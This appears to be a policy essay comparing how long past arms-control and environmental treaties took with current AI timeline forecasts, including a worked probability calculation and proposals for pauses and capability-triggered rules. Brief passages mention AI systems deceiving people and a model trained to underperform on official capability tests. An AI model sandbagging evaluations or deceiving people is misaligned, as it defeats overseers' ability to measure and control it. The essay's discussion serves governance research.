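All of these datasets start when governments begin to negotiate, or at the earliest when someone writes down a proposal. For the four slow treaties, the years before that were often the longest part of the wait. (The Geneva Protocol stands in for the warning about biological weapons, and rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

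| Treaty | Warning to start of talks | Talks to signature or adoption | Then to entry into force | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 24.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 44.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 49.8 |
| Montreal Protocol | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 25.6 |

About 73% of the combined time passed before talks began. Without biological weapons, which had by far the longest wait, the share is 60%. Guest lists the missing years as a limitation of his data.

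The result depends on the starting point. If the count starts at salience, the wait before talks was still the largest part for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at 6.8 of 11.4 years, but it was less than a year for biological weapons and 2.6 years for climate. For ozone it was zero, because the first talks are the evidence of salience. So most of the lost time passed while officials were paying little attention. Anyone who adds Guest's four years to today's date assumes that this part of the wait is over.

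The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such waits tend to end suddenly. Based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, it describes three processes that run more or less separately: officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and politics changes through elections and shifts in public mood. When all three line up, a "policy window" opens briefly, and a law that was hopeless a year earlier can pass. Kingdon also noticed that people with a favourite proposal often wait for a problem to attach it to. This fairly describes Senator Kefauver in 1962.

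His account fits the ozone story particularly well. In October 1980, American regulators had a recognised problem and a proposal to freeze CFCs, but Reagan's election closed the window until a lawsuit reopened it. The Irish proposal on nuclear weapons also stalled at the UN until an American president was willing to upset his allies and China's test had made the problem urgent.

Kingdon was writing about one government, though. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several governments at the same time, which is much rarer. Windows are also easy to identify after a law has passed but very hard to identify beforehand.

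Congress had a draft AI bill before the July 2026 attack drew attention to the problem, but political support did not form in time. Specialists have also begun to write treaty texts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) pairs each of its draft articles with a precedent from an older treaty. Governments have not opened talks on that text or any other, but a draft can be useful later, as diplomats found in 1986 when the IAEA had already written guidelines they could use.

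### Which causes fit the cases

Each of the four measures that took six months or less followed a triggering event. But triggering events seldom led quickly to limits on anything governments valued, so disasters seem to speed up measures that governments were already willing to accept. Hiroshima was the most shocking event in the table, and within six months it had led to a commission with no power to control anything. The American reactor law and the NIH guidelines were adopted without an accident.

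Similarly, all four of the fastest measures drew on earlier drafts, but writing the text is rarely the main cause of delay. Diplomats had a detailed plan for atomic energy in 1946 and a long draft on biological inspections in 2001, and neither became law.

Small groups do not reliably agree faster than large ones. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the Baruch Plan, but later settled the Non-Proliferation Treaty between them. Each member's right to block the rest is the biggest cause of delay in large groups. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect after three states had joined, while any one of 128 states can block a text on autonomous weapons.

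The number of countries negotiating still has some effect on how long a treaty takes. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* finds that world trade rounds have grown longer as more countries have taken part. The first round had 23 participants and cut 45,000 tariffs in six months, while the Doha round was unfinished after ten years. The later rounds also took on harder subjects than tariffs, so the extra countries only partly explain the longer talks.

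The best explanation for the pattern in the table is how much the governments that could block a measure had to give up. They gave up little under the treaties on accident reporting and biological weapons. The superpowers also gave up little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the United States first had to drop the Multilateral Force, and deciding to do so took up much of the delay. The Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target, entered into force in eleven months, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. ODI, a British think tank, studied agreements on the environment, finance and human rights and reached a compatible conclusion, that agreements are most likely to succeed when governments build real political support for them in advance.

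This explanation can become circular, because anyone can say after the event that states must have given up little if they signed a treaty. There is separate evidence for biological weapons, since Nixon gave them up more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. The evidence for ozone is mixed. American officials expected the benefits to be far larger than the costs, but companies had no replacement for most uses of CFCs when governments signed.

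Demands for verification nearly always slowed agreement. They helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, and caused the last big dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention saved time by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of the treaty.

Rival governments have still sometimes agreed to inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements. The best example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which abolished a whole class of weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. Talks opened in November 1981 and took six years, including a Soviet walkout of more than a year. They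 succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

### Do great powers ever give up a weapon they need?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If this is right, a treaty that stops the United States and China from building the most capable AI would have no precedent.

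They go through the treaties that look like exceptions:

- Governments banned biological weapons when the main powers already had nuclear weapons, which did the same job better. British analysts thought that germ weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but not developing them, and few officials thought that weapons in orbit would be much use.
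- The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not work well. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, once the technology looked more promising.

The 1987 missile treaty also fits the claim, because both sides kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could reach the same targets. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers fits too, because armies had many other ways to put a soldier out of action. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence cites that ban as a precedent for dealing with a new technology.

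The hardest case for the claim is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In under three months of negotiation, the five leading naval powers agreed to scrap many of their battleships, then the most powerful weapons in the world, and to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. Aircraft carriers eventually replaced battleships, but hardly any admirals expected that in 1922. One defence of the claim is that the treaty capped the number and size of battleships without abolishing them. Each country kept a fleet, and several spent the money they saved on cruisers. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

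The claim is also rather flexible, because "powerful" and "ready substitute" have no fixed meaning. Someone determined to defend it can describe almost any weapon that states gave up as weak or replaceable. Great powers have not often faced this choice, and a pattern in a dozen cases could break in the next one.

Even so, the pattern is consistent. Great powers have accepted bans on weapons they could do without and caps that left everyone with a share. They have also readily agreed to stop other countries from getting a weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent.

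Whether advanced AI has a substitute depends on what a treaty would forbid. A ban on all powerful AI would leave armies and companies with nothing comparable, but a limit on the largest training runs would still allow smaller models, which might be good enough for most purposes. Smaller models would no longer be an adequate substitute if one side came to believe that the next model would give it a decisive advantage.

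### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most research comparing AI with past hazards looks at nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Four of these objections bear directly on how long a law or treaty would take.

Governments built the atomic bomb, but private companies build AI. A president could offer to give up American bombs because the government owned them, but to carry out a similar promise about AI, he would need laws that bind companies with enormous sums at stake. Private ownership could also make rules easier to enforce. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often get away with breaking treaties, whereas a company that breaks the law faces fines and courts. They add that governments may take over the technology once they see how much power it brings.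 The ozone treaty is a better guide than the nuclear ones, because private companies made the CFCs, and the largest American producer's change of mind helped bring the treaty about.

The evidence of danger is also more disputed for AI than it was for the atomic bomb, whose effects nobody could doubt after Hiroshima. Researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the most severe predictions concern systems that do not yet exist. Governments and scientists have acted on this kind of evidence before. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole, and the biologists' moratorium of 1974 was based entirely on possible harm. But the scientists in those cases could test their main predictions within a few years, while a prediction about a future AI system may stay untested until somebody builds it.

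Inspectors would face a related difficulty, because software is much easier to hide than uranium. Several of the works that Hatz reviews suggest monitoring the specialised chips that train large models, since few companies make them. In one study, Baker argues that this could make verification no harder than problems that arms control has already solved. But chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. A thief can also steal a copy of a finished model, which is impossible with a reactor.

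The most serious difference between AI and the earlier cases is the pace of development. Nuclear arsenals also grew enormously while governments argued, but a treaty drafted in 1947 would still have covered the right technology in 1959. AI laws rely on technical thresholds, such as the number of operations used in training, and a new method can make a smaller model as dangerous as one above the threshold. Hatz suspects that even the choice of historical comparison may go out of date faster than researchers can publish.

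The ozone treaty's voted adjustments dealt with a milder version of this problem, and even the first took more than eight months to come into force. AI companies now release new models several times a year, so an AI treaty would need a faster procedure than any in these treaties.

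## Whether AI timelines leave room for delays of this length

How much faster an AI treaty would have to be depends on when dangerous systems arrive, and forecasters' dates for that differ by more than twenty years. The shortest current forecast puts the critical step in 2027, which would leave less time than governments took to negotiate any of the four slow treaties.

### What the forecasters expect

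The AI Futures Project is a small American group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. It usually forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median date of mid-2028, meaning he thought the automated coder was as likely to arrive before then as after. His colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032, respectively.

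The dates came slightly closer again in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained their preferred method. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

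log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The starting value is uncertain because it relies partly on staff surveys. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, so even a large error in the starting value shifts the forecast by only a year.

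In November the group brought its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, although people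 still directed the research. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

They then forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways. Most of the simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's figures, gave February 2027. The agreement counts for less because the methods share much of their evidence, and most of that evidence comes from one company. Some of it is employees' guesses about their own productivity. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast, unless something other than labour is limiting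 it.

Outsiders cannot easily check the figures either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, so fuller disclosure might not push the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They have only preliminary ideas about why their earlier model failed.

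Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public. The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so software could become dangerous well before any system qualified.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Under the strict definition used, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute and Metaculus both collected their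 forecasts before METR's November report.

None of these milestones is a catastrophe, and a treaty signed a month after one might still do some good. Automated AI research is the best deadline, because AI that develops its own successors could compress years of progress into months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, chose the same point for the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which aims to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research.

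### A worked example

Guest predicted how long an agreement would take but did not combine his forecast with an AI timeline. The calculation below is new and uses his figures.

His estimate of four years to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight, fits a lognormal distribution. In this kind of distribution the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so very long waits are more likely than a plain bell curve would suggest. The median is 4 years and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.42. The chance that governments have signed within *t* years is

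P = Φ( ln(*t* ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42 )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

If we count from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, mid-2028 is two years later. The natural logarithm of 2 ÷ 4 is −0.69, and dividing that by 0.42 gives −1.65. About 5% of the curve lies below −1.65, so that is the chance of a signed agreement by mid-2028.

That figure assumes governments negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of serious talks that would eventually succeed at 40%, which lowers the figure to 2%.

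The AI date is uncertain too. Suppose it also follows a lognormal distribution, with a spread of 0.8. This number is an assumption. It means that a forecaster whose median is two years away gives a 90% range from about six months to seven and a half years. The two spreads combine as

√(0.42² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.90

Putting 0.90 in place of 0.42 in the formula gives a 22% chance that governments sign before the AI arrives.

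| Median date for the AI | Forecast it matches | Signed first, AI date fixed | With the 40% | Signed first, AI date uncertain | With the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI Futures, November 2026 | 1% | Under 1% | 14% | 6% |
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 5% | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Mid-2030 | Lifland, April 2026 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| October 2032 | Metaculus | 86% | 34% | 69% | 28% |
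| Mid-2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Over 99% | 40% | 98% | 39% |

Uncertainty about the AI date raises the chance when forecasters expect the AI soon, because it may come several years later than they expect, and lowers it when they expect the AI late, because it may come early. The assumed spread could well be too narrow. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies a spread of about 1.5. Using that spread would raise the 22% to 33%.

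The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, which they probably are not, since visible progress towards dangerous AI would frighten governments into acting faster. Guest's four years already allow for some of this. Guest also expects governments to follow the agreement within months of signing it, but a treaty binds them only once it enters into force, which took another one to seven years for the slow treaties.

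The starting date is also uncertain, because the July attack may not have been a risk awareness moment. If that moment comes a year later, the chance of a signature by mid-2030 falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of one by October 2032 falls from 86% to 74%.

Starting instead from the extinction statement of May 2023 makes the outlook much better, with a 72% chance of a signature by mid-2028. But by early December 2026 three and a half of those years had passed without an agreement. Guest's curve gives a 38% chance that governments would have signed by then. They did not, so those outcomes have to come out of the sum:

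(0.717 − 0.380) ÷ (1 − 0.380) ≈ 0.54

Even 54% is far too optimistic. Guest expected talks to open within months of the risk awareness moment, and no talks on catastrophic risk have opened. May 2023 is a reasonable date for when the risk became salient, but it was evidently not the moment his forecast describes.

### An earlier answer: at least 40%

Another researcher took up Guest's question in 2023. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?*, written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre, put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more. CHARTS, Guest's name for the agreement, would restrict training, send inspectors to data centres, require chips to log how companies used them, and stop members from exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

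The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Officials in the United States or China have a 60% chance of reaching a risk awareness moment by 2026.
- Negotiations take Guest's four years, although the writer's own first guess was one or two.
- Working oversight takes another 6 to 12 months, or as little as 1 to 3 with enough preparation.
- Transformative AI, which could push world economic growth above 20% a year, has a median date of 2045.
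- About two years before that, the economy will probably depend so heavily on AI that governments can no longer regulate it at a tolerable cost.

Time is hardly a problem with those numbers, since a risk awareness moment in 2026 leads to a signature in 2030 and working oversight by 2031, twelve years before the 2043 deadline. The Bristol AI Safety Centre report does not explain how it gets from these dates to 40%. The 40% is also not the chance of an agreement. Multiplying the 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by Guest's 40% chance of serious talks gives only 24%, even with unlimited time.

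The table's 86% chance of a signature depends mostly on the 2045 date, which now looks too late. If the date is October 2032 instead, and we count from July 2026, subtracting two years for economic dependence and 6 to 12 months for oversight leaves 3.25 to 3.75 years to negotiate. The chance of a signature in that time is 31–44%. If the AI arrives in mid-2028, the deadline passed in mid-2026.

The two-year allowance is probably too pessimistic, because limits on new training runs need not take away the AI that businesses already use. The estimate for oversight looks too optimistic. The report cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors began work soon after the treaty took effect, but that was more than four years after states signed it. The report also cites bodies that governments set up in the same year they signed the nuclear test ban and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty. The test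 ban is still not in force, and Open Skies took almost ten years to take effect.

The report forecast events better than it forecast how governments would react to them. It listed developments that might alarm officials by 2026, including incidents in which AI systems caused harm or deceived people, large leaps in capability, and calls for a halt from influential people. All of these have happened, but governments have still not opened talks.

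### Slowing development first

If there is too little time to negotiate, governments or companies could gain time by slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They do not think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they expect China could probably steal the method for training one.

A slowdown of a year or two would make a large difference. Moving the AI date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 raises the chance of a signature in time from 1% to 13%, and to 38% if the date moves to the end of 2029. These figures are before applying Guest's 40%.

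In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that the world lacks the means to do so, and that every company and country is under pressure not to be the first to slow down.

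The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). METR was in the middle of its study at the time and found acceleration at Anthropic.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on security. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continue and will make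 up part of the lost time.

A six-week delay is very short compared with a four-year negotiation. Even if every company in the world matched it, the chance of a signature by the new date would rise only from 1% to 1.5%.

Competition is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a longer pause. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American pause would then raise the chance that a treaty is signed in time from 1% to about 5%. The draft estimates that the next competitor is a couple of years behind those two countries, so a joint pause would help far more. But a joint pause needs China's consent, which is the main thing the treaty talks would have to secure.

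This objection does not rule out a slowdown, because the two governments could agree on a short pause much faster than on a permanent treaty with inspections. A pause of a few months would also be easier to trust, since neither side could gain much by cheating, though this advantage shrinks if AI is already speeding up its own development.

American politics is another obstacle. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, both rejected the September call. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train models on, so Huang has an obvious interest in more training. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes critics who suspect the laboratories' motives too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators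 slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open.

A slowdown might also suit the AI companies financially, because each new model costs much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, though it had other good news that day. This possible financial interest is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

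Companies may not be legally free to agree on a slowdown among themselves, because a joint promise by competitors to hold back their products could count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A statute would remove that doubt, but the timing would then depend again on how fast Congress legislates.

### Shortening the negotiation

Governments could instead try to agree faster. If preparation cut Guest's median from four years to two, the chance of a signature by mid-2028 would rise from 5% to 50%, and by the end of 2027 from 1% to 25%. For the mid-2028 date, a two-year slowdown would have the same effect.

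MIRI wrote its draft treaty partly so that leaders would have a text ready when they wanted one. It works through limits on computing power:

- Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² operations is free of restrictions.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Several models already public in 2025 exceed it, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek at about 4 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep using existing models but not train new ones above the limit. Members would also find and register the world's AI chips, check how their owners use them, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, could later change the thresholds.

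Keeping the council so small is sensible, because a single objector among many countries has often stopped a treaty. But a prepared text would save time only on drafting, and the two governments that are hardest to persuade would still have to agree. MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and that under the treaty the United States would lose its lead and might have to expose sensitive information. The text could also go out of date, because algorithms improve and each year 10²⁴ operations can train a more capable model.

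Governments might gain some of the time they need by agreeing in stages. MIRI's draft includes a plan for building up gradually to the full treaty, and the Bristol report suggests that governments could agree in principle within a year or two and settle the details later. The channel that Washington and Beijing promised for reporting AI incidents could be a modest start.

Companies can take early steps quickly when no ratification is needed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. That is about four months after the accord was signed, but the promises are voluntary and do not limit training.

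If governments negotiate a treaty in stages, they can stop after an easy one. Binding limits took effect less than four years after the ozone convention, but almost thirteen years after the climate convention. A first stage would therefore need to set a firm date for the next. It would help most if it included work that takes a long time, such as building a register of chips, so that inspectors had less to do after the main treaty.

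### Rules that wait for a capability

A legislature could also pass a law now but have its strictest duties begin only when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Companies would have less reason to fight the law today, and the legislature wouldn't have to pass a new one in the middle of a crisis.

Amodei's November essay proposes something like this for American federal law. UA.News reports that he prefers it to a cap on computing power. Under his proposal, companies could not train or deploy a model above a given level of capability without matching safeguards. A regulator would set the levels. He also proposes an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. A separate rule would bar companies from using any new model for work on capabilities during its first 14 days.

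METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, one every month or two. If each counted as much stronger than the last, the longer wait of 60 days would stop most of them from helping to develop the next. How much the wait matters depends largely on who decides what "much stronger" means.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its protections work at one level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman did not say what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

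Both plans depend on measuring capability, which is harder than counting operations. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. A company might also train a model to do badly on the official test, or fail to notice what the model can do. A rule that applied only on release would miss the models METR studied, which were used inside the company. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment before training and before internal use, with outside experts working inside the company to check.

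Counting operations is cruder but easier to verify, and inspectors can do it before a model exists. Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone, with high computing use triggering an inspection and the results determining which duties apply. Such a rule would still take time to pass. California's weaker law took effect almost two years after the state's first bill was introduced. If Congress started in January 2027 and took as long, the rule would take effect near the end of 2028.

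### If there is plenty of time

People who expect powerful AI around 2050 can reasonably say that a law or treaty is not urgent. If the table uses that date, almost any negotiation finishes in time, and the chance of a treaty depends only on whether governments want one. A law written today would also regulate systems that may look nothing like the ones that eventually become dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's record partly supports this view. Lifland's expected date for an automated coder moved by a year and a half in three months, and in November the whole group changed its forecast because of evidence from one company. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for permanent restrictions. But every revision the group published in 2026 moved the dates earlier, and the experts with the longest timelines have a record of underestimating progress.

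The history of treaties also weakens the argument for waiting. Governments had twenty years or more to deal with several earlier hazards and did not negotiate for most of that time. Extra decades would help only if officials used them, for instance to build ways of monitoring chips or to settle what inspectors may see. Those preparations are useful whether the AI comes in 2028 or 2050, and none requires limiting AI today.

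### The case against haste

Critics of early regulation often cite Britain's Red Flag Acts. An 1865 law required self-propelled vehicles to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament did not free light motor cars from these rules until 1896, by which time France and Germany had a clear lead in making them.

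The story is a poor example of haste. Parliament wrote the 1865 law for heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. It had already passed another law on the same vehicles in 1861. In 1878 it relaxed the rule, cutting the distance to 20 yards and dropping the national requirement for a flag. The trouble came when the rule stayed in force after a very different machine appeared, which would have happened even if Parliament had debated the original law for ten years.

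The Patriot Act, which the government later used to collect most Americans' telephone records, is a better example of a mistake made in a hurry. An AI law rushed through after a disaster could give officials similar powers over computers and communications. It could also protect today's largest companies from competitors or delay useful medical research. These risks are reasons to write the law before a disaster, when legislators still have time to read it.

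The Red Flag Acts do support the narrower point that AI rules need a quick way to change. A regulator could revise thresholds every year, and a statute could expire unless legislators renewed it. However, companies can also easily lobby officials to weaken a rule that is easy to update.
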